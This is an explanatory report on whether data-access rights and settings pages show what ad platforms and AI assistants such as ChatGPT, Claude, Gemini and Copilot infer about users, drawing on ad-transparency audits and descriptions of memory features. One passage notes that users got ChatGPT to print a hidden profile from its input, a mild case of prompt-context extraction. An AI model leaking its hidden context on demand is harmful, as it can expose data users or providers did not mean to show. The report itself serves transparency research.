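# Whether access and profiling-disclosure rights can reveal what an AI assistant infers about its users

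## Ad Settings, inferred profiles and the right of access

AI assistants such as ChatGPT infer things about their users, often things the users never mentioned. A system may store an inference as a note, attach it to an account as a category, or hold it only while the model works out an answer. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data, gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, to demand corrections and, in some cases, to demand deletion. Many providers also run a *settings page* that shows users what the company says it holds or assumes about them. It is an open question whether these rights and pages let a user or an outsider check what an assistant has inferred about somebody, and the same question arose years earlier in online advertising.

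### Google's Ad Settings page

In March 2009 Google began to show "interest-based" ads on YouTube and on its partners' websites. Until then it had chosen ads mainly by what a person was doing at that moment, so someone who searched for a digital camera saw ads for cameras. *Making ads more interesting* (Google, 2009) explained that the company would now associate categories such as gardening, cars or pets with a person's browser, based on the sites that person visited. Google conceded that tailored ads "raise questions about user choice and privacy". Part of its answer was a page called Ads Preferences Manager, where people could view, delete or add categories. In a companion post for the advertising trade, Google (2009) described these inferred categories as the ones "we think they fall into".

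The page also had a commercial use, because a user who deletes "pets" and adds "hiking" makes the ads more relevant. Google expected more relevant ads to bring advertisers and publishers higher returns. For that purpose, the page had to show the categories users might usefully correct, but not necessarily everything.

Google later renamed the page Ad Preferences and then Ad Settings. By 2015, when *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) described it, the page displayed inferences about a user's demographics as well as interests, and users could edit both. Yahoo and Microsoft offered similar pages. The companies disclosed little about how these pages worked, so outsiders could not tell how much of the underlying profile the pages displayed.

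Google made a bolder claim in 2018, when *Greater transparency and control over your Google ad experience* (de Lurand Pierre-Paul, 2018) announced that the redesigned page showed "all the different factors" behind a user's ads in one view. Some factors were interests that Google estimated from activity while the user was signed in. For example, watching football highlights might lead to an ad for football shorts. Others were facts that users had supplied, such as an age of 40, which would reduce the number of ads they saw for student exchanges. Advertisers also supplied information, such as whether a person had visited their site. There was reason to doubt that the page showed every factor, because experiments on the earlier version had found that ads changed with a user's browsing while the page stayed the same.

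Hennessy (2022), in *Google I/O*, announced in May that My Ad Center would replace Ad Settings, and the rollout began in October. According to Dischler (2022), in *Your ads, your choice*, signed-in users could now adjust or switch off categories such as education, relationship status and industry, while Ad Settings remained for people who were not signed in. AdExchanger's *Google Intros Privacy Controls For YouTube, Search And Discover* adds that Google also guesses household income. The same article quotes Hennessy as telling reporters that Google had until then given users no control over its "synthesized inferences". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier announcements and with PPC Land's *Google to launch My Ad Center replacing Ad Settings*, which noted that users of the old page could already turn off specific interests and update their gender, age and languages. AdExchanger also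 pointed out that Google benefits from the new controls, because its data about users improve each time they confirm or correct a guess.

Google has acknowledged that it guesses which categories its users belong to. On a help page online in June 2024, it gave the example of someone who searches for nappies and is placed in the category "Parents of toddlers", and warned that "Sometimes our estimates are wrong". The June 2026 version still lists categories among the things users can control, but Google has removed the passage on how it assigns them. Google's *Get started with My Ad Center* directs users to a privacy tab to manage their categories.

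My Ad Center also covers only the information that Google uses to personalise ads. Dischler promised that the company never uses health, race, religion or sexual orientation for that purpose. That promise does not rule out that another part of Google's systems has inferred something about a user's health, and a page about ads would have no reason to display such an inference.

### Personal data and the rights over it

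The GDPR covers the personal data an organisation holds, whether or not the organisation displays it. Article 4, reproduced in *CHAPTER I* on the website of the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection regulator, defines the basic terms. *Personal data* means any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The definition does not require the information to be true or to come from the person. The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which for an AI assistant is normally the provider. *Profiling* is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, and the article's examples include health, economic situation, interests and reliability.

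An *inferred trait* is a conclusion about a user that the user did not state, such as an income level, a health condition or an age band. The GDPR does not use the term, but EU data protection regulators addressed the idea in 2017, when the Article 29 Working Party, then their joint body, published draft guidelines on profiling. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the guidelines described profiling as creating "new" personal data that people have not provided themselves.

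An *access request* is a person's legal demand for the personal data an organisation holds about them, under Article 15 of the GDPR or a similar law elsewhere. It is one of several rights in the CNPD's *CHAPTER III*, of which five matter most for inferred traits:

- Copy: the controller must hand over the personal data it is processing (Article 15).
- Explanation: the controller must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, including profiling (Article 15).
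- Correction: the controller must put right inaccurate data and complete incomplete data (Article 16).
- Deletion: the controller must erase data on certain grounds, for example when it no longer needs them (Article 17).
- Objection: a person can tell the controller to stop some kinds of processing, and for direct marketing needs no reason (Article 21).

The controller has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. It can charge a fee or refuse only if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

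People easily confuse the right to a copy with the right to data portability in Article 20, because both end with the user receiving a file. Portability exists so that people can move to another service. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, explains in *Respect individuals’ rights* that portability covers data the person provided and data the organisation observed, such as readings from a connected device, but not data the organisation created from these. A music service would have to pass on a customer's song lists but could keep back its estimate of the customer's age. According to Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests*, the EDPB's draft guidelines extend the right of access further, to data that an organisation derives from other data, though it is harder to say how far that reaches in practice. The difference matters for the *data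 export*, the file a provider produces through a download tool and often offers as its answer to an access request, because an export designed for portability could leave out every inferred trait and still meet the portability requirement.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Data stripped of direct identifiers would not count as personal for an organisation without the means to re-identify the person, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The member states rejected that change in their negotiating position of October 2026, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament had yet to settle its own position, so the existing definition stands. The proposal would probably have made little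 difference to notes and labels that a provider keeps under a user's login, since the provider can tell whose they are.

### What a user said, what a system recorded and what it concluded

Suppose that in one week a user, Ruth, asks an assistant to find a cheap hotel near a railway station, write a reply asking a debt collector for more time, and draft an email to her manager requesting sick leave. The provider records the conversations. A system might infer from them that Ruth is poor and ill, although she never said so.

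The conclusion might also be wrong, even if her statements and the record of them are accurate. She may be booking the room for her son, answering a letter meant for a previous tenant, and taking two days off with a cold.

The sick-leave email comes from *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), which points out that a language model could infer from such a request the sender's role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health. The paper describes this process as two hops. A system first extracts explicit facts from a user's messages, such as "User asked for help with a sick-leave email". In deployed assistants, these facts are roughly what users see as memories. The system then combines them with general knowledge about the world to reach further conclusions, such as "User may have an ongoing health problem".

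To see how people react to the second kind of statement, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. In their example, a user mentions waking up with a fever again and offers to send some work to a client that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while sick. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users evaluated 215 inferences about themselves. On average they were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was right and they did not want the system to have it. Some wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed. Others accepted accurate inferences but wanted to restrict who else could use them, which in legal terms is closer to an objection than to a correction. The study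 is small, and it does not show that ChatGPT had drawn or stored the same inferences, only what a model can infer from a chat history when asked to.

Records and conclusions can overlap. A system that writes "user is in financial difficulty" into a file has recorded a conclusion, and the entry may look no different from the facts around it. In Ruth's case the idea that she is poor and ill could sit in four places:

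- a *saved memory*, a short note that the assistant stores and reads again in later chats, such as "Ruth has money problems";
- a *chat-history summary*, a digest of her past conversations that the provider's system writes and gives to the model as context;
- a *segment label*, a category that a classifier assigns to her account, such as "low income" or an advertising interest in budget travel;
- a *run-time belief*, present in the model's internal activity while it answers her and not saved anywhere.

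"Belief" is a convenient word for the last. It means that the model's computation carries the information that this user is probably poor and ill, and that this information can affect the reply. It does not imply consciousness. The assistant might suggest hostels before hotels, or add a line about free clinics, and afterwards there would be no entry recording the inference for Ruth to request.

### Three separate questions

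If Ruth wants to know whether the assistant takes her to be poor and ill, she needs the answers to three questions, which are easy to run together:

1. Does any record of the inference exist?
2. Does the law require the provider to disclose it?
3. Can anyone tell whether the disclosure is complete?

Suppose a user sends an access request and gets back her conversations and one saved memory, "prefers hotels near stations". The provider may have nothing more to send. The reply is then complete, even though the model may infer that she has a low income each time it reads her old chats. Alternatively, the provider may have stored a "low income" label and believe that it can lawfully withhold it. The law leaves some room for that belief. Custers and Vrabec (2024) observe in *Tell me something new* that people are unlikely to learn much from using their rights if those rights exclude inferred data,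 but that if the rights include it, their limits are hard to draw and they may conflict with trade secrets and other people's privacy. A third possibility is that the law plainly requires the provider to disclose the label, and the provider has missed or withheld it.

Ruth receives the same file in every case, so reading it more carefully will not show her what the provider left out. She would need evidence from outside the file, and the obvious place to look is the system's behaviour.

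Researchers could do this with Ad Settings because they could vary what a simulated user did, then look at both the ads and the settings page. They still had to decide what a complete page would show. Datta and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect an advertising network to reveal everything, since that would include other users' interests, and proposed that the page should show any interest the network has inferred about the person viewing it. They added that nobody can check even this precisely. A network may infer one interest, display it, and then serve ads for a second interest that tends to go with the first. An outsider who sees those ads cannot tell whether the network also inferred the second interest and left it off the page. Ruth faces the same difficulty with her hotel. If the assistant offers her a hostel, the cause may be a label she has never seen, or only the word "cheap"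 in her message.

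## How well advertising settings pages matched the ads people saw

Datta and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing for *opacity*, which is narrower than a lack of completeness. They defined opacity as occurring when some browsing activity has a significant effect on the ads a user sees but none on the settings page. If visits to certain websites change the ads but not the page, the page omits information that was used to choose the ads. Researchers can compare the ads with the settings page without knowing what, if anything, Google has concluded about the user.

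According to Datta and colleagues, Wills and Tatar had already found in 2012 that Google's ads could change without a corresponding change on the settings page, but their study was small and mostly manual and had no statistical analysis. The changes in ads could therefore have been due to chance, since two people who open the same news site a minute apart may see different ads anyway.

### How AdFisher worked

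Datta and colleagues built a tool called AdFisher, which runs controlled experiments on simulated users, called agents. Each agent was a Firefox browser with no history or cookies. All the agents ran on one machine, so that differences in location or operating system could not affect the ads. AdFisher randomly picked half the agents to visit websites on a chosen topic, usually the topic's 100 most popular sites according to the ranking service Alexa, while the other half did nothing. It then recorded each agent's Ad Settings page and the text ads that Google served it on a news site, in most experiments the *Times of India*.

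Ads change over time, and the researchers' equipment could run only ten agents at once. They therefore ran the agents in blocks of ten, split each block at random between the two groups, and compared agents only with others in the same block.

AdFisher next tested whether the two groups saw different ads. It trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, on the titles and web addresses of the ads that 900 agents had seen. This method could find differences that nobody had thought to look for, which a researcher would miss by counting ads containing a word such as "alcohol". AdFisher then used the classifier to predict, from the ads alone, which of 100 other agents had visited the websites. If the visits had made no difference to the ads, the classifier should have been right about half the time.

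A classifier can beat 50% by luck, so AdFisher applied a permutation test. Suppose the classifier places 81 of the 100 agents in the right group. AdFisher keeps the ads and guesses as they are, shuffles the record of which agents in each block visited the websites, and counts the correct guesses again. It repeats this many times (a million, in one experiment). If the visits had no effect, the real record is one random assignment among many, and a fair share of the shuffled records should also produce 81 or more correct guesses. The proportion that do is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. The test does not assume that one agent's ads are independent of another's, which matters here because all the agents drew on the same pool of ads and the same advertisers' budgets.

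### Rehab ads and an empty settings page

To test the page for opacity, the researchers had AdFisher run 100 blocks of 10 agents, and half of the agents in each block visited websites about substance abuse. Afterwards, none of the 500 exposed agents had any interests listed on its Ad Settings page. The classifier could still tell the groups apart with 81% accuracy (p < 0.00005 after correction for the number of experiments). It could do so because ads for Watershed, a drug and alcohol rehabilitation centre, made up about 16% of the ads the exposed agents saw and none of those the other agents saw.

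The researchers repeated this experiment in several forms and tried four other topics, all in 2014:

| Websites visited | Ads collected from | Classifier accuracy | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | *Times of India*, May | 81% | below 0.00005 |
| Substance abuse | *Times of India*, July | 98% | below 0.00005 |
| Substance abuse, with all agents first visiting ten popular sites | *Times of India*, July | 65% | below 0.00005 |
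| Substance abuse | *Guardian*, July | 62% | 0.03 |
| Disability | *Times of India*, May | 75% | below 0.00005 |
| Mental disorders | *Times of India*, May | 59% | 0.159 |
| Infertility | *Times of India*, May | 57% | not significant |
| Adult websites | *Times of India*, May | 52% | not significant |

In the disability experiment, the exposed agents saw ads for a mobility lifter and for standing wheelchairs 1,076 times, and the other agents never saw them. This time Google added interests to the settings page, but none related directly to disability. Datta and colleagues also count this as a failure of transparency, although their definition of opacity requires that the page not change at all. Under that definition, a company could avoid being classed as opaque by displaying any new interest, even an irrelevant one.

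The null results for the last three topics do not prove that the page was complete, and more null results would not prove it either. Google might have recorded the visits at a time when no advertiser wanted to reach such people. Datta and colleagues also mention that Google could have noticed that all the agents shared one internet address and stopped varying their ads. A single positive result, however, is enough to prove that the page omitted something.

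It is less clear what the page omitted. Datta and colleagues suspected remarketing, in which a company advertises to people who have already visited its website. Watershed's site was among the 100 that the agents visited, and the site behind the wheelchair ads was on the disability list. If they were right, Google could have shown Watershed's ads because it had a record of the browser visiting the site, without inferring that anyone had a drug problem. The page could then have listed every interest Google had inferred and still omitted the reason for the ads.

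The researchers could not confirm this from outside or say whether Google or the advertiser was responsible, but they thought the ads broke Google's rule against remarketing based on health information. Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues (2018) report in *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* that Google added a statement of this limitation to the page after the AdFisher study appeared. According to Google, the 2018 redesign also made visits to advertisers' sites visible.

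### Editing the page

AdFisher also tested whether the controls on the page affected the ads. All the agents visited a dating site that added "Dating & Personals" to their interests, and half of them then deleted it. An ad titled "Are You Single?" appeared 2,433 times to the agents that kept the interest and 78 times to those that deleted it. Overall, the ads shown to the two groups differed significantly (corrected p < 0.00003).

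A repeat in July with different dating sites found no significant overall difference. A narrower test, which counted only ads containing words such as "dating" or "romance", found a fall from 109 ads to 34. The same tests for an interest in weight loss were not significant after correction. This suggests that deleting a displayed interest could reduce related ads, at least for some interests. The agents that had visited the rehab sites had nothing to delete, so they could only have opted out of personalised ads altogether, which also changed what agents saw.

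Settings could affect ads in ways users would not expect. In another experiment, run in May, all the agents visited job sites, half with their gender set to female and half to male. Ads for a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the "male" agents and 318 times to the "female" agents. By July those ads had almost disappeared, and a repeat of the experiment found no significant difference. Users who checked the settings page in May would have seen their gender displayed correctly but would not have learned that it affected which ads they saw.

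### Facebook's explanations

AdFisher could detect that an ad depended on an agent's browsing, but it could not recover the advertiser's instructions. Researchers can get closer to those instructions by buying their own ads or by working from users' own platform data, as *What Twitter Knows* (Wei, Stamos and colleagues, 2020) did.

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) studied Facebook's ad explanations in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They recruited 35 people, mainly colleagues and relatives, to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they received and the text behind the "Why am I seeing this?" button. The researchers then ran 135 ad campaigns aimed at these volunteers, 96 of which reached at least one of them. Because the researchers had chosen the targeting criteria, they knew what a full explanation would contain.

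Andreou and colleagues specified two or three targeting criteria in 79 campaigns, but Facebook's explanations never gave more than one. If the criteria were of the same kind, such as two interests, Facebook always showed the more common one. For example, an ad aimed at people interested in both video games and photography gave only video games as the reason, because more Facebook users have that interest. The researchers point out that a malicious advertiser could exploit this by adding a criterion that almost everyone meets, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which might then appear in place of a sensitive one.

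Some explanations were misleading as well as incomplete. The researchers specified no location in 65 campaigns, yet every explanation included a statement that the advertiser might want to reach people in the place where the user was.

Facebook also had a settings page, Ad Preferences, and according to *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (2019), the interests listed there were ones that Facebook did offer to advertisers. Anyone with "Watches" on the list could be targeted by campaigns aimed at people interested in watches. But the page had gaps. Andreou and colleagues checked their volunteers' pages every day and compared them with the explanations attached to ads. Across 24 of the 35 people, they found 205 attributes that Facebook had given as the reason for an ad but had never shown on the page. Fifty-five of these came from the users' own profiles, such as a school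 or a relationship status. Facebook had little reason to hide those from the people who had entered them, so at least some of the gaps probably came from careless design.

A larger omission was that the settings page showed no information from data brokers, which compile information about people from sources such as loyalty cards and public records. At the time, brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made targeting criteria that Facebook offered in the United States, including income and net worth, which Facebook would have struggled to work out from its own data. If an advertiser used one of the brokers' criteria, the explanation named the broker but not the criterion. If Ruth had received an ad because a broker had put her in a low income band, she could have learned only that a broker such as Acxiom had provided some data.

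When the page listed an interest, it seldom gave a usable reason for it. Andreou and colleagues collected 9,929 of these reasons and judged 97% of them imprecise. A typical reason was that the user had liked a page or clicked on an ad related to the interest, but Facebook didn't identify the page or ad. The user therefore wouldn't know what to avoid if she wanted to stop Facebook from drawing the same conclusion again.

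Facebook later improved its explanations of individual ads. Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2024), in *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players*, found that Facebook listed every interest an advertiser had used. Google told users that an ad was based on an estimate of their interests but did not say which interest. Twitter listed only one interest, even if the advertiser had chosen several, and LinkedIn gave one reason from each category.

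### Sensitive interests on Google's page

Caravaca and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that Facebook had assigned sensitive ad preferences to 43% of EU citizens. Google's page showed few sensitive interests, and the reason is hard to establish.

Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*, followed 158 people for a week in late 2022. A browser extension saved a copy of each person's Ads Settings page after every fifth web page they visited, and a separate model estimated which interests an advertiser might infer from those visits. Of the distinct interests the model inferred across all participants, 12% were sensitive, compared with 3% of those on Google's page. Google had trackers on sites in every sensitive category, so it had the opportunity to make the same inferences.

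The researchers' model was right only about 71% of the time, so the comparison is rough. Even if the gap is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Google may have declined to put people in sensitive categories, as its advertising policy would suggest, which would be good for privacy. Or it may have made the inferences and kept them off the page, which would be bad for transparency. The page would look the same either way. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether sensitive browsing changed the participants' ads, which this study did not test.

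It did show how quickly the page could change. The number of attributes on a typical participant's page changed 28 times in the week, and only two people's totals stayed constant. Someone who looked once would have had no indication of what Google had listed the day before. These figures describe the older page, not My Ad Center.

### Wrong guesses

Many of the traits that companies displayed were wrong, or at least of no interest to the person. In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019) collected the profiles of 220 people in Pakistan and the United States from Google, Facebook and two data brokers, BlueKai and eXelate. Of the dozens of large advertising companies the researchers checked in 2017, only these four had a working settings page. Google listed an average of 42 interests per person and Facebook 524. Participants said they were strongly interested in only 27%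 of a random selection of the interests that Google, Facebook and eXelate listed for them.

Participants reported that ads linked to their low-rated interests were rarely useful, which weakens an argument advertisers might make, that people do not always know what will interest them until they see an ad for it. It was also hard to see where the interests had come from. Participants' browsing over the previous 100 days could explain less than 9% of a typical profile at Facebook or either broker, and 45% at Google once the researchers added search histories. Some of the rest may have come from phones or older activity, which the study did not fully capture.

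Few people had tried to correct these lists. Between 72% and 91% of participants, depending on the country and the company, had never visited Google's or Facebook's settings pages. About one in six Americans said they had edited their lists, yet they rated their interests no more relevant than the Pakistani participants did, none of whom had edited anything. Bashir and colleagues suggest that the Americans may have exaggerated or made only small changes, or that the companies may have added new, mostly irrelevant interests afterwards.

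Five years later, Caravaca and colleagues found similar results when they had 154 people rate 45,310 interests from one to five stars. People gave four or five stars to 42% of the interests from LinkedIn, 40% from Google, 39% from Facebook and 37% from Twitter. A very simple method, which took the 25 most frequent topics among the websites a person had visited in the past two months, reached 47%.

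The companies may know which of their guesses are poor. On Facebook, participants gave four or five stars to 62% of the interests advertisers had used to target them, compared with 39% of all the interests on their lists. Caravaca and colleagues conclude that the platforms rank interests internally and hide the ranking from users. Part of the difference could also arise because advertisers tend to choose popular interests, which participants generally rated higher. If there is a hidden ranking, users are missing an important part of their profile, because a list of 300 interests is hard to interpret if the company relies on only 20 of them.

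Google did better on basic demographics. Tschantz and colleagues asked participants on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk for their age and gender and for a copy of their Ad Settings page. At the time, the page had two sets of guesses, one for Google's own services and one for ads elsewhere on the web. Among the 397 people who had signed in to Google, the page showed the right gender for 66% or 74%, depending on the set, and the right age band for 67% or 65%.

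Reitinger and colleagues put the equivalent figures in late 2022 at 95% for gender and 89% for age, which they describe as much higher than before. Most of the apparent improvement comes from a difference in counting, because Tschantz and colleagues included people for whom Google had displayed no guess. Without those people, their figures rise to at least 90% for gender and to between 80% and 88% for age. The biggest change was in how often Google displayed an age or gender. Some of the correct answers may not have been inferences, because people can give Google their age and gender when they open an account.

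In the study by Caravaca and colleagues, Google guessed people's circumstances less accurately than their gender or age. It was right about gender 94% of the time and age 84% of the time, but only 66% of the time about home ownership and 62% about relationships. Household income, the guess closest to Ruth's case, appeared for only 11 participants and was right for 7 of them.

These figures cover only what the companies chose to display. Tschantz and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the guesses on the page were the ones Google used to target ads. The scores therefore cannot establish that a page is complete or that the company is hiding a better profile.

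### Targeting without a named trait

Some ads do not depend on any trait that a settings page could list. Facebook lets an advertiser upload its customers' email addresses or phone numbers, and then shows the ad to those who have accounts. Andreou and colleagues collected 696 explanations that referred to an advertiser's own list or to a person's past contact with the advertiser. Facebook's settings page showed users which advertisers held their contact details, but the explanations did not show which detail the advertiser had uploaded. A user could not tell whether a shop had her phone number or only an old email address.

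In another 1,314 explanations, the stated reason was that the advertiser wanted to reach people "who may be similar to their customers". This reason is harder to check than being on a customer list, because the advertiser has supplied no criterion such as "interested in video games", and the user doesn't learn who the customers are or how she resembles them.

Facebook has since moved further in this direction with Advantage+ audiences, which leaves more of the targeting to AI. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), a large audit of Facebook users, argues that this threatens transparency because explanations of ads have relied on the criteria that advertisers chose. If an advertiser specifies very little and a model decides who sees the ad, there may be no such criteria to report. Facebook also infers ad topics from users' activity and lets users choose to see fewer ads on particular topics,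 but the audit found these controls ineffective.

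## What assistants store about their users

Advertising companies mostly sort people into categories. AI assistant companies do this too, but they also keep notes about their users in ordinary sentences. A user could easily check a sentence such as "Ruth has money problems" if the company shows her the same text it gives the model. Some companies say they do this, while others show users a separate summary.

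Providers keep these notes because a language model does not normally change between chats. When Ruth opens a new chat, the model's only information about her is the text the provider's software puts in its input. That text includes her message and may include saved memories, a chat-history summary or passages from old chats. Segment labels usually go to other software, which uses them to select, for example, the safety rules for an account or the ad to display.

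### Saved memories

An assistant normally saves a memory with a *tool call*, a short command that the model produces partway through a chat and the provider's software carries out. If Ruth mentions that she is vegetarian, the command might be to store "User is vegetarian". The software attaches the note to her account and adds it to the model's input in later chats. Ruth can tell the assistant to remember something, but the model can also save a note without being asked.

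ChatGPT has had saved memories since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT*. Users can read them in a list and delete them one by one. On some accounts, users can also edit or search the list and look at earlier versions, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI now calls this the "legacy" system, and its newer system relies on a continually updated summary.

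Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction with its assistant, Claude. An older system summarised each user's chats once a day. In 2026 Anthropic replaced it for most users, as announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, and Claude now saves short files on separate topics during the chat. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the settings page lists everything Claude remembers, and users can open, edit or delete each file. This is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes about its summary. It resembles Google's 2018 claim about Ad Settings, and outsiders would have to test it in a similar way.

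By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow it to store them, and Claude then displays a notice each time it does. It never saves some details, including criminal history, immigration status and financial account numbers. Under the default, Ruth's request for sick leave should leave no note about her health. It is less clear whether Claude would store her debts, because Anthropic's examples of sensitive subjects do not include money problems, although the list ends with "other similar areas". She might therefore find a file about her finances and none about her illness. Anthropic also designed Claude not to save anything from chats that draw on a user's linked financial accounts, but that would not cover a letter to a debt collector that Ruth pasted into an ordinary chat.

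Microsoft describes some of Copilot's saved memories as inferences. For Copilot Chat users with a Microsoft 365 account, it says that what Copilot "infers from your chats becomes memories that you can manage", such as a person's job role or the skills they want to improve. Copilot displays "Memory updated" when it saves something on request, and users can delete memories from a list. Copilot may also merge related memories or update old ones, so a listed memory may no longer match anything the user remembers saying.

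The French company Mistral AI takes the opposite position about its assistant, Vibe. In *What is the Memories feature?*, it promises that the feature stores only what users explicitly include and does not save information inferred from their prompts. This should rule out "Ruth has money problems", but the line between recording and inferring is hard to draw. "Ruth owes money to a debt collector" looks like a plain record of her request, even though it would be false if she was answering a letter meant for the previous tenant.

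Google's assistant, Gemini, lets users save standing instructions, called "Saved info" in some regions. An older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car". When Gemini used such a note, it usually listed "Your saved info" among its sources, though Google warned that the label could appear by mistake. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* that in late October 2026 Google was still developing a fuller list of what users had explicitly asked Gemini to remember.

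Meta AI also stores details about users, such as a favourite kind of food. If a user has linked several accounts in Meta's Accounts Center, Meta shares the details across them, so something Ruth mentions in one account could affect an answer in another. Meta also personalises the assistant's answers using the age and gender on a user's profile and interests based on activity across its products, including which ads the user views. Meta AI could therefore suggest a cheap hotel to Ruth because of what she had looked at on Instagram, and she would find no stored detail about hotels or money to explain it.

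### Summaries of past chats

In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a second kind of memory. According to the forum post *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier chats even if it had saved no memory from them. The Decoder complained that OpenAI had not clearly explained how the two systems differed or worked together.

Users soon found that the new system contained a profile they could not see in their settings. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes uploading a photograph of his dog and asking ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. Without being asked, ChatGPT added a sign in the background for Half Moon Bay, a Californian town near his home. He then got ChatGPT to print the text about him in its input, which was a long profile with sections on his preferences, the topics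 of his past chats, "Helpful User Insights" and statistics about how he used the product. *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a profile with the same kinds of sections that he extracted from his own account.

A model can make mistakes when it repeats its input, so either text may be inexact. But two people with separate accounts would be unlikely to get matching headings if ChatGPT had made them up. The profiles also show why a list of saved memories could mislead users. Ruth might have deleted every item on the list and concluded that ChatGPT had no information about her, while the model still received a profile that mentioned her debts.

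OpenAI's newer system, called improved memory, can also show users a *memory summary* on the settings page. Users can type in a correction or highlight a passage to correct. A list called Sources may also appear below a reply, with links to the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that helped personalise it.

Neither feature gives users the model's full input. The Sources list may leave out some of the factors behind a reply. OpenAI describes the summary as "a high-level view" and acknowledges that it may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or from sources it does not display individually. OpenAI does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If illness and debt count as unsuitable, the summary would omit what Ruth wants to check. She can therefore rely on the summary if it mentions her money problems, but she cannot conclude much if it doesn't.

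ChatGPT's memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search, so a search for restaurants might include a dietary preference that the user did not mention in that chat. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks through a user's history only when relevant context is likely to improve the answer, so Ruth could ask the same question twice and get a personalised answer only once.

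Google collects "chat summaries and personalised insights", according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Users had no convenient way to see what Gemini had gathered about them until November 2026, when Google began to roll out its own memory summary. According to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026), the summary sorts personal details under headings such as relationships, work and interests, lets users edit or delete them, and keeps a history of changes. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) calls it a "snapshot view" of what Gemini remembers. Google says users can see and edit "what Gemini Apps understands about you", but it does not promise that the summary contains every insight or reproduces the wording that the model receives.

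Google officially offers the feature only to adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan, use Gemini in English and have both Memory and activity-saving turned on. But Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country. Google names consent as its legal basis for Memory under EU and UK law, so Gemini may keep a memory of some users in Europe who are not officially eligible for the page that displays it.

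Gemini's memory can also include more sensitive subjects than Claude's does by default. Google warns that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats. According to a help page from early 2026, people who connect apps such as Gmail, YouTube and Google Photos also get answers based on insights about them, their relationships and the "people in their world". Users must identify their own face in Photos before Gemini can personalise answers with their pictures. Gemini's summary of a user in Ruth's position might therefore mention money problems because of a bank's email, even if she had never asked about debt.

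Google's list of the data it collects includes information about the steps its systems take to answer a prompt, "like model thinking steps". Many current models write working notes before they reply, and those notes can contain remarks about the user, such as "she seems short of money, so suggest hostels". If Google keeps those notes, an inference made while answering a prompt becomes a stored record, although nobody set out to add it to a profile.

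Microsoft gives users of its personal Copilot a less direct view. They can ask "What do you know about me?", and Copilot summarises its memory. They can also tell it to forget an item, and Microsoft suggests repeating the question to confirm the change. This is a weak check, because anything Copilot left out of the first summary could also be missing from the second. In its privacy FAQ, Microsoft promises that Copilot does not remember demographic or other sensitive data, and never personalises conversations on the basis of age, gender, health or politics. Microsoft filters out passages from past conversations that may be sensitive, but its software must at least briefly classify Ruth's sick-leave email as being about illness in order to exclude it.

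A few business customers of Anthropic still use an older version of Claude's memory. According to an August 2026 version of the feature's help page, Anthropic stored a summary of each chat alongside the conversation and combined insights from the whole chat history into an overall summary every 24 hours. Anthropic added the overall summary to every new chat outside the user's projects, and users could view and edit it.

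### Searching old chats

A provider can keep Ruth's old chats and search them when she asks something new, without deciding in advance what is worth remembering about her. On Claude's paid plans, users can ask the assistant to find an earlier discussion, and the search appears in the chat as a tool call, with links to the conversations it found. Anthropic calls this method retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

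Such systems often search with *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, usually several hundred or more, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for the user's question, compares it with those of the stored passages and fetches the closest matches. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two lists by the product of their lengths:

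cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

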